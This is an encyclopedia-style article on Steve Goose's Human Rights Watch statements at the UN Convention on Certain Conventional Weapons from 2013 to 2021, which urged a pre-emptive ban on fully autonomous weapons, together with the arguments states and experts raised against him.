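# Steve Goose's statements on banning killer robots at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 2013–2021

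## Who was Steve Goose speaking for, and to whom?

Steve Goose directed the Arms Division of Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that investigates abuses around the world and presses governments to stop them. From 2013 to 2021 he campaigned at the United Nations in Geneva for a ban on weapons that would find and attack targets without a person making the decision. He addressed the governments that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons.

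Diplomats in the CCW call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, campaigners call them killer robots, and Human Rights Watch usually wrote "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean the human role in targeting and attack decisions that they want the law to require. Goose wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using the weapons, agreed before any military fielded them.

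*How to Ban Killer Robots, and Why It's Time* (2019), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' flyer for a briefing at which Goose spoke, credits him with an instrumental part in four earlier weapons treaties: the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers, the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines, the 2003 protocol on clearing explosive remnants of war and the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions. He and Human Rights Watch also co-founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which received the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. The flyer is his own side's account, but his work on these treaties explains a good deal about his later tactics. The laser and explosive remnants protocols are part of the CCW, but governments made the mine and cluster munition treaties outside it. Goose told Euronews (2021) that they could make a treaty on killer robots outside it too.

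The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed the pattern of the landmine campaign, with Human Rights Watch again among the founders. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) describes as the first in-depth report on fully autonomous weapons by a non-profit body. The campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013. By that November it had 45 member organisations in 22 countries, according to a press release in Scoop, *UN: Seize the opportunity for action on killer robots* (2013), and a steering committee of nine NGOs, including Human Rights Watch. Six years later it had 130 members in 60 countries.

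Mary Wareham, not Goose, coordinated the coalition. She worked in his division at Human Rights Watch, and Human Rights Watch (2013) listed her as both arms division advocacy director and coordinator of the Campaign. At official meetings, Goose usually spoke for Human Rights Watch and Wareham for the coalition. On 2 September 2016, she told delegates that she worked for Human Rights Watch but was speaking as coordinator of more than 60 organisations (Human Rights Watch, *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, CCW Fifth Review Conference Preparatory Committee*, 2016). Goose had addressed the same committee for Human Rights Watch two days earlier.

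The Campaign's only subject was killer robots, but Human Rights Watch brought at least one other to the CCW. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting* (2014), Goose proposed negotiating on killer robots and incendiary weapons at the same time, as states had done with blinding lasers and landmines in the mid-1990s. He addressed both subjects again in the Human Rights Watch statement of the same title from 2015 and in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons* (2016). On 24 November 2017, he spoke to the CCW for another coalition, the International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW, 2017), about bombing and shelling in populated areas.

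He did speak as one of the Campaign's representatives at side events, the briefings that campaigners or states hold at the UN alongside an official meeting. The Campaign put him on its closing panel at the first CCW talks, with Wareham as moderator (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014). The other panellists were Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate, and Jayantha Dhanapala, a former UN disarmament chief. *Geneva killer robot side event* (2014), published by Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that Dhanapala headed, confirms that Goose took part.

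### How the convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty that sets general terms and leaves particular weapons to separate protocols. It has five protocols, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots explained in *First UN meeting on killer robots*, including Protocol III on incendiary weapons and Protocol IV, which banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. Goose wanted a sixth protocol to ban fully autonomous weapons, and he and his colleagues called it "Protocol VI" in their speeches.

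The countries that have joined the convention are called states parties, or High Contracting Parties in the CCW's own documents. There were 117 in May 2014, and Human Rights Watch (2016) counted 123 in December 2016. They include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and most of the countries that were then building more autonomy into their weapons. The forum appealed to campaigners because a ban agreed there would bind the militaries that mattered most.

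The CCW was a difficult forum because it decides by consensus, so one objecting state can block a proposal. Wareham recalled that, despite broad support, campaigners could not be sure of getting even the first talks in 2013, because a single country could have stopped them.

States parties meet every November. Roughly every five years they hold a larger Review Conference, which can open negotiations on a protocol. Between these meetings, working groups operate under a mandate, a decision that sets what they may discuss, for how long and to what end. Killer robots first came up in informal meetings of experts, held once a year from 2014 to 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) notes that, despite its name, the CCW's GGE is open to every interested state,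 along with UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and registered NGOs. Between 84 and 94 countries attended each of the five meetings from May 2014 to April 2018.

NGOs can speak, circulate documents and hold side events. They have no vote and no part in the consensus, so Goose could not propose or block a decision. Human Rights Watch could not submit a working paper either, because only states can. NGOs also speak after governments. When the first meeting of experts opened in May 2014, thirty countries spoke in the general exchange of views before nine NGOs took the floor after the break. *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016), a speaker list kept by the disarmament monitoring project Reaching Critical Will, places Goose about sixty-fifth in the opening debate, after every government that spoke.

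Even so, this access was generous by UN standards. Michael Møller, then acting head of the UN in Geneva, praised the CCW's "open rules" in 2014 and thought no forum was better suited to the subject. At a later annual meeting, however, Russia objected to observers taking part. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, states then held the whole session informally and negotiated its final document behind closed doors.

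Much of the argument at these meetings was about existing law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Under the Martens Clause, an old rule within that law, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where no treaty applies. A weapons review is a state's own legal check of a new weapon, required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Governments that saw no need for a new treaty tended to cite these reviews, while campaigners tended to cite the Martens Clause.

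### The first statement, 14 November 2013

Human Rights Watch first raised killer robots in a CCW plenary on 14 November 2013, the day before governments decided whether to discuss them. About half of the speech concerned other weapons. The speaker briefly welcomed the proposed talks on autonomous weapons, then turned to incendiary weapons and their use in Syria. Human Rights Watch had documented at least 56 incendiary attacks by the air force there in a year. Investigators had looked closely at four of them and counted 41 civilians dead and 71 wounded. The speaker asked governments to strengthen Protocol III, made a plea about explosive weapons in populated areas, and then returned to robots.

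The speech objected mainly on moral grounds. It said that robotic systems "should not be making life and death decisions on the battlefield" because that would be inherently wrong, and that people should always keep meaningful control over "targeting and kill decisions". It added that the weapons would probably violate international humanitarian law, and mentioned technical, proliferation and societal concerns, leaving the details to a memorandum that delegates had.

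Goose then argued for acting early. He said a ban would have a humanitarian effect and, "best of all", a preventive one (the published text puts "preventive" in capitals). It would spare civilians and soldiers harm from "emotionless, compassionless machines operating outside of human control". Protocol VI would be "the most important achievement in the life of the CCW", he said, and work on it might revive a body that usually acted after disasters had happened.

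The argument has an obvious weakness when it follows the figures from Syria. Human Rights Watch could count the victims of incendiary bombs, but could only predict those of a weapon that, by the Campaign's own account that week, did not yet exist. This allowed governments to answer that they did not yet know what they would be banning, and many did.

The speaker asked for five days of talks instead of the three under discussion, and governments settled on four. The speaker also asked governments to adopt national policies, to put in place the national moratoria that the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions had called for, and to return in a year and agree to negotiate. The speaker then handed the microphone to "my Human Rights Watch colleague, Mary Wareham", who spoke for the Campaign. In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement* (Wareham, 2013), she called the proposed talks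 the first step on a ladder and urged governments to "climb high".

### The record, and who delivered it

The published text of that first speech is not the only one that omits the speaker's name. Sources identify Goose as the speaker of five of the ten plenary statements in the table below. Human Rights Watch headed four of them "Delivered by Steve Goose, Director". Three of these also covered incendiary weapons, and the fourth, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015), replied to a panel of legal experts. The same line heads his briefing two days later, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event* (2015). Human Rights Watch (2016) published the fifth plenary statement, from 12 December 2016, without a speaker's name, but Reaching Critical Will lists "Mr. Stephen Goose" as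 speaking for the organisation that day and Wareham as speaking for the Campaign the next.

That leaves five statements: the speech of November 2013, Human Rights Watch's statements at the start of the first two meetings of experts (Human Rights Watch, 2014, 2015), its statement telling governments that the CCW was failing (Human Rights Watch, 2017), and its statement of 9 April 2018. Wareham can hardly have given the first four, because they refer to her, by name or by title, as someone else. On the day of the fifth, she spoke for the coalition in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (Wareham, 2018).

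Goose probably gave the five speeches. In December 2016 he introduced "my colleague Mary Wareham" in almost the same words as the unsigned speech of April 2015. But the Human Rights Watch entry on the Campaign's delegation list for May 2014 also includes another senior figure, Bonnie Docherty, the researcher and Harvard law lecturer who wrote the organisation's reports on the subject. She could also have read out a statement. The speeches are therefore safe to quote as Human Rights Watch's position, but they are only probably Goose's own words.

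Information about the side events comes from press notices and programmes. For November 2015, the source is an advance notice from Human Rights Watch, which a Japanese blog reposted as *キラーロボット禁止に向けた取組を強化せよ*. For 22 November 2017, it is Wareham (2017), in *Report on Activities*. Goose also gave interviews, including one to the Arms Control Association four days after the first meeting of experts closed.

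| Date | Occasion | Is Goose's name on record? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2013 | Side event, annual meeting | Yes, in the press release | Scoop |
| 14 November 2013 | Plenary, annual meeting | No | Human Rights Watch |
| 13 May 2014 | Plenary, first meeting of experts | No | Human Rights Watch |
| 16 May 2014 | Side event, "The Way Forward" | Yes | Pugwash |
| 20 May 2014 | Interview | Yes | Arms Control Association |
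| 13 November 2014 | Plenary, annual meeting | Yes | Human Rights Watch |
| 13 April 2015 | Plenary, second meeting of experts | No | Human Rights Watch |
| 15 April 2015 | Plenary, same meeting | Yes | Human Rights Watch |
| 17 April 2015 | Side event, same meeting | Yes | Human Rights Watch |
| 9 and 13 November 2015 | Side events, annual meeting | Yes, in an advance notice | *キラーロボット禁止に向けた取組を強化せよ* |
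| 12 November 2015 | Plenary, annual meeting | Yes | Human Rights Watch |
| 31 August 2016 | Plenary, preparatory committee | Yes | Human Rights Watch |
| 12 December 2016 | Plenary, Fifth Review Conference | Yes, in the speaker list | Reaching Critical Will |
| November 2017 | Plenary, first GGE meeting | No | Human Rights Watch |
| 22 November 2017 | Side event, annual meeting | Yes | Wareham |
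| 9 April 2018 | Plenary, second GGE meeting | No | Human Rights Watch |
| 13 November 2019 | Side event, annual meeting | Yes | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 13 December 2021 | Interview | Yes | Euronews |

Most of this material is easiest to find as text. Sound recordings could settle some of the doubtful cases. Wareham's reports direct readers to UN audio of the meetings of May 2014, November 2017 and April 2018, which cover three of the five unsigned speeches. Less of the material is on video. Euronews filmed its interview with Goose. The Campaign released a short film about the May 2014 talks and, according to its *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban*, also recorded a side event on 14 December 2016, but neither is a record of his plenary speeches.

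Goose's name does not appear in the plenary record on killer robots after the spring of 2018. Human Rights Watch (2018) made another unsigned statement that August. In 2019 Wareham spoke for the coalition at the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' (2019) appearance in March and at the Campaign's (2019) in November. Goose sat on a side-event panel the day before the November appearance. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, Gerry Simpson of the organisation's Crisis and Conflict Division delivered Human Rights Watch's *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference*, and Goose made his case to Euronews instead. Wareham later delivered Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), and Docherty delivered its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on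 Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) on 1 September 2026. Goose was still commenting on the subject in May 2024, when a Human Rights Watch release, which a Japanese blog reposted as *キラーロボット条約へ大きな支援* (2024), quoted him on the growing support for treaty negotiations and gave his title as arms campaigns director.

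## Why did he say these weapons should never exist?

Goose's main objection was that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it performed. He also expected fully autonomous weapons to break the laws of war, to leave nobody accountable for unlawful deaths, and to spread to governments that abuse human rights. On 15 April 2015, he made all these objections in Human Rights Watch's reply to a panel of lawyers at the second meeting of experts.

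Diplomats answered him in the same meetings. The United States and Greece published their replies in full. Most of the other replies come from the activity reports of Wareham, who campaigned for the ban and chose what to summarise. She compiled the reports from posted statements and colleagues' notes.

### The moral line

Goose was already making the moral objection when Human Rights Watch (2012) announced *Losing Humanity*, a year before the CCW took up the subject. At the first meeting of experts, in May 2014, the Human Rights Watch speaker, probably Goose, accepted that greater autonomy could have military and even humanitarian advantages. But the speaker called full autonomy "a step too far" and a new method of warfare that "should never come into existence".

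Goose ranked ethical and moral concerns first, and did so more firmly over time. In April 2015 he placed them "perhaps first and foremost". On 9 April 2018 the Human Rights Watch speaker, again probably Goose, said that they "trump all" the legal, technical and security concerns, and asked delegates to keep their "basic revulsion" in mind during the week's technical discussions.

Better technology cannot refute an appeal to revulsion, but the revulsion might weaken as people get used to the technology. In 2014, according to Wareham, Canada suggested that the "ugh factor" might vary between societies and fade as civilian robots became common. Germany also observed that people come to accept technologies they once rejected, and it did not want society to get used to weapons "deciding life and death" before anyone had thought through the ethics.

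In April 2015, Canada asked about the dignity of the people whose lives such weapons might save. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. Goose did not accept the premise, because he thought the weapons would endanger civilians. But Human Rights Watch addressed the question in *Heed the Call* (2018), arguing that even a weapon that protected life adequately would violate human dignity, because it would choose its targets by algorithm and reduce people to objects. Someone who puts saving lives first could accept this argument and still favor using the weapon.

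The U.S. Delegation (2015) replied that governments should separate "what is legally prohibited from what is morally undesirable", or the talks would stall in hypotheticals, and that armed conflict violates human dignity whatever the weapon. Acheson (2015), in *Rights and responsibilities of humanity*, an editorial for a group in the Campaign, accepted the point about dignity but still thought there was something "particularly undignified" about violence by machine. Acheson also reported a more practical argument from Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, that a commander can refuse on moral grounds to carry out a lawful attack, while an autonomous weapon probably could not.

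Israel and the United States also disputed that a machine would decide anything. The US delegation said in 2014 that "weapons systems don't make decisions", because people set the criteria and the machine compares what it senses with them. A year later Israel said that such weapons would "operate as designed and programmed by humans". If so, nobody would be ceding a decision to a machine. Goose's position holds only if setting criteria in advance is not the same as deciding on each attack that follows. In August 2016, according to the text Human Rights Watch published, he explicitly asked for human control over targeting and kill decisions "in each individual attack".

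### Could a machine obey the laws of war?

Goose told the lawyers in April 2015 that fully autonomous weapons were highly unlikely to comply with international humanitarian law. He said distinction and proportionality require human judgment, "something that machines are unlikely to ever attain". He did not explain why, but his colleague Bonnie Docherty had in Human Rights Watch's legal statement of May 2014. Where fighters live among civilians and wear no uniform, a soldier has to work out what a person intends from cues such as tone of voice and body language. Docherty argued that people can read these cues because they identify with others, and that a robot could miss or misread them. For proportionality, she said, someone has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage at the moment of attack, but no human would be involved by then.

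Two roboticists debated the question on the first day of that meeting. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain". He said that properly developed robots could be faster and smarter than soldiers, behave more ethically and save civilian lives. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which co-founded the Campaign. He replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that there was no quantitative method for balancing civilian deaths against military advantage. He added that nobody could predict how the weapons would behave against an enemy who adapted to them, or when different machines encountered each other.

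Sharkey and Arkin were partly talking about different periods, Sharkey about existing technology and the foreseeable future, and Arkin about what research might achieve. Arkin was also less of an opponent than his role in the debate suggests. He thought a ban was premature, but he opposed deploying the weapons unless they could comply with the law, and he supported a moratorium while researchers found out whether the humanitarian benefits were real.

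Israel made the optimistic case. In 2014 it called the assumption that machines could never reach certain capabilities "unfounded". It said people could limit a weapon to particular places, targets and tasks, and program it to hold fire and wait for instructions when a situation was unclear. In 2015 Israel added that "prudent employment" of the weapons might even promote compliance with the law.

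Other governments were closer to Goose's position. Norway found it difficult to see how the weapons could meet the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Germany said that, in its view, "the technical capability will not be possible". Britain listed ten questions that its targeting staff ask before validating a target, and said that answering them was beyond current technology and any then envisaged. It still saw no need for new law, so not every government that doubted the machines supported a ban.

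The weakest part of Goose's argument was the word "ever". Sweden thought in 2014 that the law effectively ruled the weapons out for the time being, but that technical progress might change this. Greece went further in its *Statement by Greece at the CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015). It compared any verdict on compliance at that stage to an oracle of Delphi, and asked what legal basis there would be for prohibiting a weapon if it followed every rule and was more precise than one under human control.

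### Who would answer for an unlawful killing?

Human Rights Watch released *Mind the Gap: The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots* for the April 2015 meeting, and its speaker presented the findings in plenary on 13 April. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists "Mr. Steve Goose" as the organisation's speaker in that debate, so he gave at least one of the five unsigned speeches.

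In Human Rights Watch's statement, Goose gave the report's argument that nobody might be held liable when a weapon picks its own target and kills unlawfully. Courts normally punish people for crimes they committed or controlled. The programmer, the manufacturer and the military personnel involved could each escape liability because none of them had meaningful control over the attack. Human Rights Watch also found significant hurdles in civil law, so victims might have nobody to sue. Goose said the result would be no deterrence of future crimes, no retribution for victims and no social condemnation of whoever was responsible.

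He put the claim more strongly two days later, when he said that personal accountability would be "virtually impossible in most situations".

Israel replied that the people who intend to develop and use an autonomous weapon are responsible for making sure it operates lawfully. Britain described its chain of accountability and the responsibility of commanders. Thilo Marauhn, a German law professor, had made a similar case in 2014. He argued that the decisive moment was the launch of the attack, and that the programmer, the commander and a civilian supervisor would all remain subject to the law. ICRAC objected that Marauhn was treating the launch as the final human decision when the real decision had passed to the machine.

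These replies are strongest when someone does wrong deliberately. The United States could foresee a person using an autonomous weapon in a criminal attack, and *Mind the Gap* gives little reason to think that this person would go free. The case is harder when a commander launches a tested weapon in good faith and it kills people nobody expected it to attack. Calling the commander responsible does not show that a court could convict. Norway worried about this gap in 2015, and France wanted delegates to examine the chain of accountability and the criminal law behind it. But Australia had asked in 2014 about a commander's responsibility when an existing guided weapon unexpectedly misses. Unforeseen deaths already pose a problem for the law, so Goose needed to show that autonomy would make it much worse.

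In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia later placed responsibility on the official who gives a weapon its task and orders its use. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia holds that people must remain accountable but that each state may choose how. Victims of an attack would then rely largely on the state that carried it out.

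### The Martens Clause

Human Rights Watch used the Martens Clause to turn the moral objection into a legal one. The Russian jurist Fyodor Martens proposed the clause in 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Docherty argued that robots would fail both its tests because they could not show compassion, which the principles of humanity require, and because the prospect of machines deciding who dies "shocks the conscience of many".

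On 15 April 2015 Goose said there was already "considerable evidence" that the weapons offended public conscience. He regretted that the panel had not mentioned the Martens Clause and was "glad that Greece referred to it a few minutes ago". But Greece had raised the clause to question it. Its delegate said the clause was the only legal principle that came to mind, asked whether such a general principle was enough to produce binding rules, and answered, "We have our doubts." As a purely legal matter, Greece thought weapons reviews were the only practical solution for the time being.

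Greece also disputed Docherty's claim that concern about the Martens Clause largely drove the ban on blinding lasers. It said that states banned the lasers because they broke an existing rule against superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, which a future autonomous weapon might not break.

The United States rejected the legal argument the next day. Its delegation said the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon and only recognises that customary principles still apply where no specific rule exists. It accepted that humanity and public conscience were a useful basis for discussing ethics and might in time point to emerging norms. In 2014 it had warned that following public opinion would mean rewriting the law whenever opinion changed.

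In *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch answered that this narrow reading makes two of the clause's three terms redundant, since there was no reason to list humanity and public conscience separately if they only repeat established custom. At the other extreme, some lawyers treat each as an independent source of law, so that a weapon offending either is automatically illegal. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view, using them to interpret other rules in cases of doubt. A 2017 analysis on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that the case for a ban in *Losing Humanity* "obviously relies" on the broad reading. By 2018 Human Rights Watch had a more cautious fallback, that the clause at least gives states factors to consider. That is a good argument for negotiating a ban, but it does not show that the weapons are already unlawful.

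Russia's position in April 2015 is unclear. According to Wareham's notes, it called the clause an integral part of customary law and "a very significant barrier" to "limiting the development" of the weapons. Russia probably meant that the clause restrained development, since it also said that losing control of the weapons was unacceptable, but read literally, the remark makes the clause an obstacle to restrictions. Russia was clearer in 2021, when it wrote that humanity, public conscience and human rights could not be the "sole sufficient condition" for restricting or banning a weapon. It repeated this in 2024.

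### Narrow missions, policing and arms races

Several governments and two of the lawyers on the April 2015 panel suggested that autonomous weapons might be useful and lawful in very limited circumstances. The year before, Britain had given the example of using them where there were no civilians, under a high level of human oversight. The Czech Republic had been willing to ban autonomous "search-and-destroy" missions but not autonomous defence against aircraft.

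Goose called it "inconceivable" that armed forces would confine the weapons to such roles. Once one country fielded them, others would follow, including some with little respect for the law. He said the history of warfare shows that once acquired, weapons "will be used in any ...". Docherty had argued more cautiously that even forces that usually obey the law might be tempted in dire circumstances if they already had the weapons.

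American policy at the time offers evidence for both sides of this argument. The Department of Defense allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select people as targets. A major military had therefore adopted the kind of limit that Goose thought would fail. But the limit applied "absent higher level approval", so senior officials could lift it without changing any law.

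Goose gave no historical example in that speech, but incendiary weapons, his other subject at the CCW, provide one. Protocol III restricts where armed forces may use them. In August 2016 he told delegates that Human Rights Watch had recorded at least 18 incendiary attacks in Syria in nine weeks, and he attributed them to the joint Syrian-Russian operation. This supports his view that armed forces ignore limits on weapons they already have. It does not show that all of them will, and a government that ignores a restriction may also ignore a ban.

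On 13 April 2015 he also predicted that governments would use the weapons outside war, for riot control, border control and other policing. There, he said, they were "perhaps even more likely" to break human rights law than the laws of war. The argument came from *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), which Human Rights Watch described as the first detailed assessment of the weapons in law enforcement. The report found that they threatened the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The right to a remedy depends on accountability, since a bereaved family needs someone to hold responsible.

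This warning met less resistance. The United States agreed that human rights law and national law would govern any use in policing, border control or crowd control. Ireland was troubled by the possibility of such uses and suggested that the Human Rights Council consider them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015).

Pakistan and Belarus shared Goose's fear of a "global robotic arms race"; Pakistan spoke in 2014 of an "unchecked robotic arms race". In 2015, Iraq's delegate said that Islamic State had bought armed drones on the black market, and asked how anyone would keep autonomous weapons from terrorists. Others doubted that the weapons would make war more likely. Nils Melzer, a legal expert on the 2014 panel, pointed to states' existing duties to settle disputes peacefully and review new weapons. The United States suggested that the weapons might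 make governments more willing to send peacekeepers, which could save lives.

### The experts and officials he cited

In April 2015, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told governments that artificial intelligence researchers were still working out their position on a ban. In November, Goose said that more than 3,000 AI experts and roboticists had "endorsed our call for a preemptive prohibition", according to the text of his speech published by Human Rights Watch. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, supports his figure, giving more than 3,100 expert signatures by March 2016, plus 17,700 other endorsers.

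He also reported the letter's warnings accurately. The Associated Press' *New report calls for ban on 'killer robots' amid UN meeting* (2016) quotes the letter's prediction that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and its estimate that they were years away, "not decades". But Goose summed up the experts' message with Human Rights Watch's own phrase from May 2014, "these weapons should never come into existence". Not everyone expected the weapons to be cheap, either. Olivier Madiot, a French lieutenant colonel, had told the first meeting of experts that they would probably cost a lot to buy and maintain.

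In April 2018 the Human Rights Watch speaker gave two new examples of revulsion. Leading AI experts had threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean research institute, if it developed autonomous weapons in its work with an arms manufacturer, and KAIST had promptly said it would not. Thousands of Google employees had also objected to an AI project with the US military. The KAIST case fits the argument better, because the speaker said it was still unclear whether Google's project could lead to autonomous weapons. Google's employees may have been objecting to military work in general.

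Goose made his boldest claims about outside support in August 2016. He told delegates that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had called for a pre-emptive ban treaty in testimony to the British Parliament that June. He also said that General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had "expressed support for a treaty" the week before. As evidence, he quoted Selva calling human control over the final decision to use weapons "a fairly bright line that we're not willing to cross". The quotation shows that Selva shared Goose's concern about human control, but not that he backed a ban. In it, Selva describes a limit the US military set for itself and does not mention a treaty. Nine months earlier, the United States had told the CCW that its policy neither encouraged nor prohibited developing the weapons.

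## Why did he want a new treaty, and was a duty of human control the same as a ban?

Several governments thought that existing international humanitarian law and national reviews of new weapons would be enough for autonomous weapons. On 15 April 2015, two lawyers on the panel at the second meeting of experts, William Boothby of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University, agreed that the law could already deal with these weapons. According to Wareham, they rejected both a ban and a moratorium and recommended weapons reviews.

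Goose saw no relevance in what he called Jensen's "history lesson" about abandoned, century-old proposals to ban submarines and the use of balloons as weapons platforms. He told delegates to look at the bans of the past 20 years. In 1995 the CCW had banned blinding lasers in advance, despite initial opposition that he called "much stronger" than any so far to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Military lawyers had called bans on landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unachievable, and Goose named Boothby as one who had said so about cluster munitions. Governments adopted the two treaties anyway, in 1997 and 2008. In the text Human Rights Watch published, he predicted that the legal objections would "fade away" again and that countries would agree on a comprehensive ban "in a matter of a few years".

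### Would existing law be enough?

Britain told the same session that there was "no reason to believe" humanitarian law could not cope with "an evolution in automation". That week, a Foreign Office spokesperson told the Guardian that Britain saw no need for a prohibition because the law "already provides sufficient regulation for this area", as quoted in The Independent's *UK government backs international development of 'killer robots' at UN*.

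The American position was less final. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Meier (2015), the head of the US delegation, called it "premature" to decide where the talks should lead. He described US policy as adding senior approvals and technical criteria to the normal process for acquiring weapons. By the end of the week, the United States was proposing a document on how to review any new weapon, as an interim step.

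China asked the lawyers why states had created the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if reviews were enough, since the review rule dates from 1977, before either treaty. Human Rights Watch had made a similar point in May 2014. Its speaker said that if existing law could handle every problematic weapon, "there would be no need for the CCW to exist", according to Human Rights Watch's text. The speaker argued that some weapons, such as poison gas and cluster munitions, are objectionable by nature and not just when armies misuse them, and so need their own law. The history shows that states have often wanted more than general rules, but it does not settle whether autonomous weapons belong in the same group as poison gas. Boothby and Jensen would have said that they do not.

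Reviews also could not address Goose's main objection. The United States said its reviewers ask whether a weapon's intended use would cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is indiscriminate, and whether the law already prohibits it. None of these questions is about whether a machine should decide to kill someone, so a weapon that Goose thought should never exist could pass all three.

He gave more practical reasons for a treaty in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2014 article under his own name in Ethik und Militär. He wrote that humanitarian law governs only the use of weapons, while a treaty could also prohibit developing and producing them. A ban would set one rule for every country and remove the need to judge the legality of each attack. It would also stigmatize the weapons, which might restrain even countries that never joined the treaty.

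The British NGO Article 36, a Campaign member named after the review rule, doubted that reviews worked well even for ordinary weapons. In *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), it said that few states complied with the rule, and that they disclosed little and followed no common standard. It also opposed a proposed "legal pause" that would let development continue. In its experience, states that already have a weapon tend to argue that it must be legal because nobody has prohibited it. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC, the third lawyer on the panel, encouraged reviews but said the weapons raised too many issues to leave to individual states.

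Reviews have one advantage over a pre-emptive ban, because lawyers have a design to examine, while governments that ban a weapon in advance have to rely on a forecast. Goose conceded in his article that nobody could prove technology would fail to solve the problems. Since nobody could prove it would succeed either, he invoked the precautionary principle, under which whoever wants to do something risky must show that it is safe.

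The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, disagreed. It said in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that arguments for bans based on current technology "make little sense". The sensors that help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians. If so, a ban also carries a risk, and the precautionary principle does not settle which risk to take. This is a good reply to Goose's view that the weapons were highly unlikely to comply with the law, but it does not answer his moral objection.

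### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

The laser protocol is Goose's best evidence that governments can ban a weapon before anyone uses it, and can do so by consensus in the CCW. The United States and China had prototypes, he wrote, but neither had fielded them. The landmine and cluster munition treaties are better evidence that governments can overrule their military lawyers. But armies had used both weapons widely and left many victims before the treaties banned them, and governments made both treaties outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China did not join either treaty.

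Goose wanted governments to use the CCW to ban, in advance, a weapon that some of the strongest militaries might come to value highly. None of his three examples meets all of these conditions. Submarines were more relevant than he allowed, because navies found them too useful to give up. He also looked only at the past 20 years, which left out most of the failed attempts to ban weapons.

On 12 November 2015 he gave delegates a Human Rights Watch memorandum, *Precedent for Preemption*, that compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers in detail. He said it showed that a pre-emptive ban was "both possible and desirable" (Human Rights Watch). The memorandum draws five parallels. People had objected to both weapons on grounds of conscience, feared for civilians and expected the weapons to spread. The ICRC warned in 1995 that a blinding laser would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle", much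 as the AI experts of 2015 expected autonomous weapons to be cheap.

The other two parallels concern the law and technology. In 1995 India thought blinding lasers were already illegal and Argentina thought no law covered them, yet both favored a protocol. Sweden explained in a working paper that a general principle is not enough when states need a definite answer about a particular weapon. Governments also worried about losing useful lasers. The United States agreed to the protocol on the condition that it could still use lasers for targeting and range-finding, and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight.

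The memorandum also acknowledges that blinding lasers were one type of weapon and would not have changed warfare much, while fully autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform it. Human Rights Watch concluded that this difference made a ban more urgent.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof drew the opposite conclusion twelve days later. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) combines her historical study with a similar one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. It helps, for example, if the weapon is ineffective or easy to replace, if armed forces do not yet rely on it, if the ban is narrow, and if others can detect violations. She found that only one of the twelve, pressure from civil society, favored a ban on autonomous weapons.

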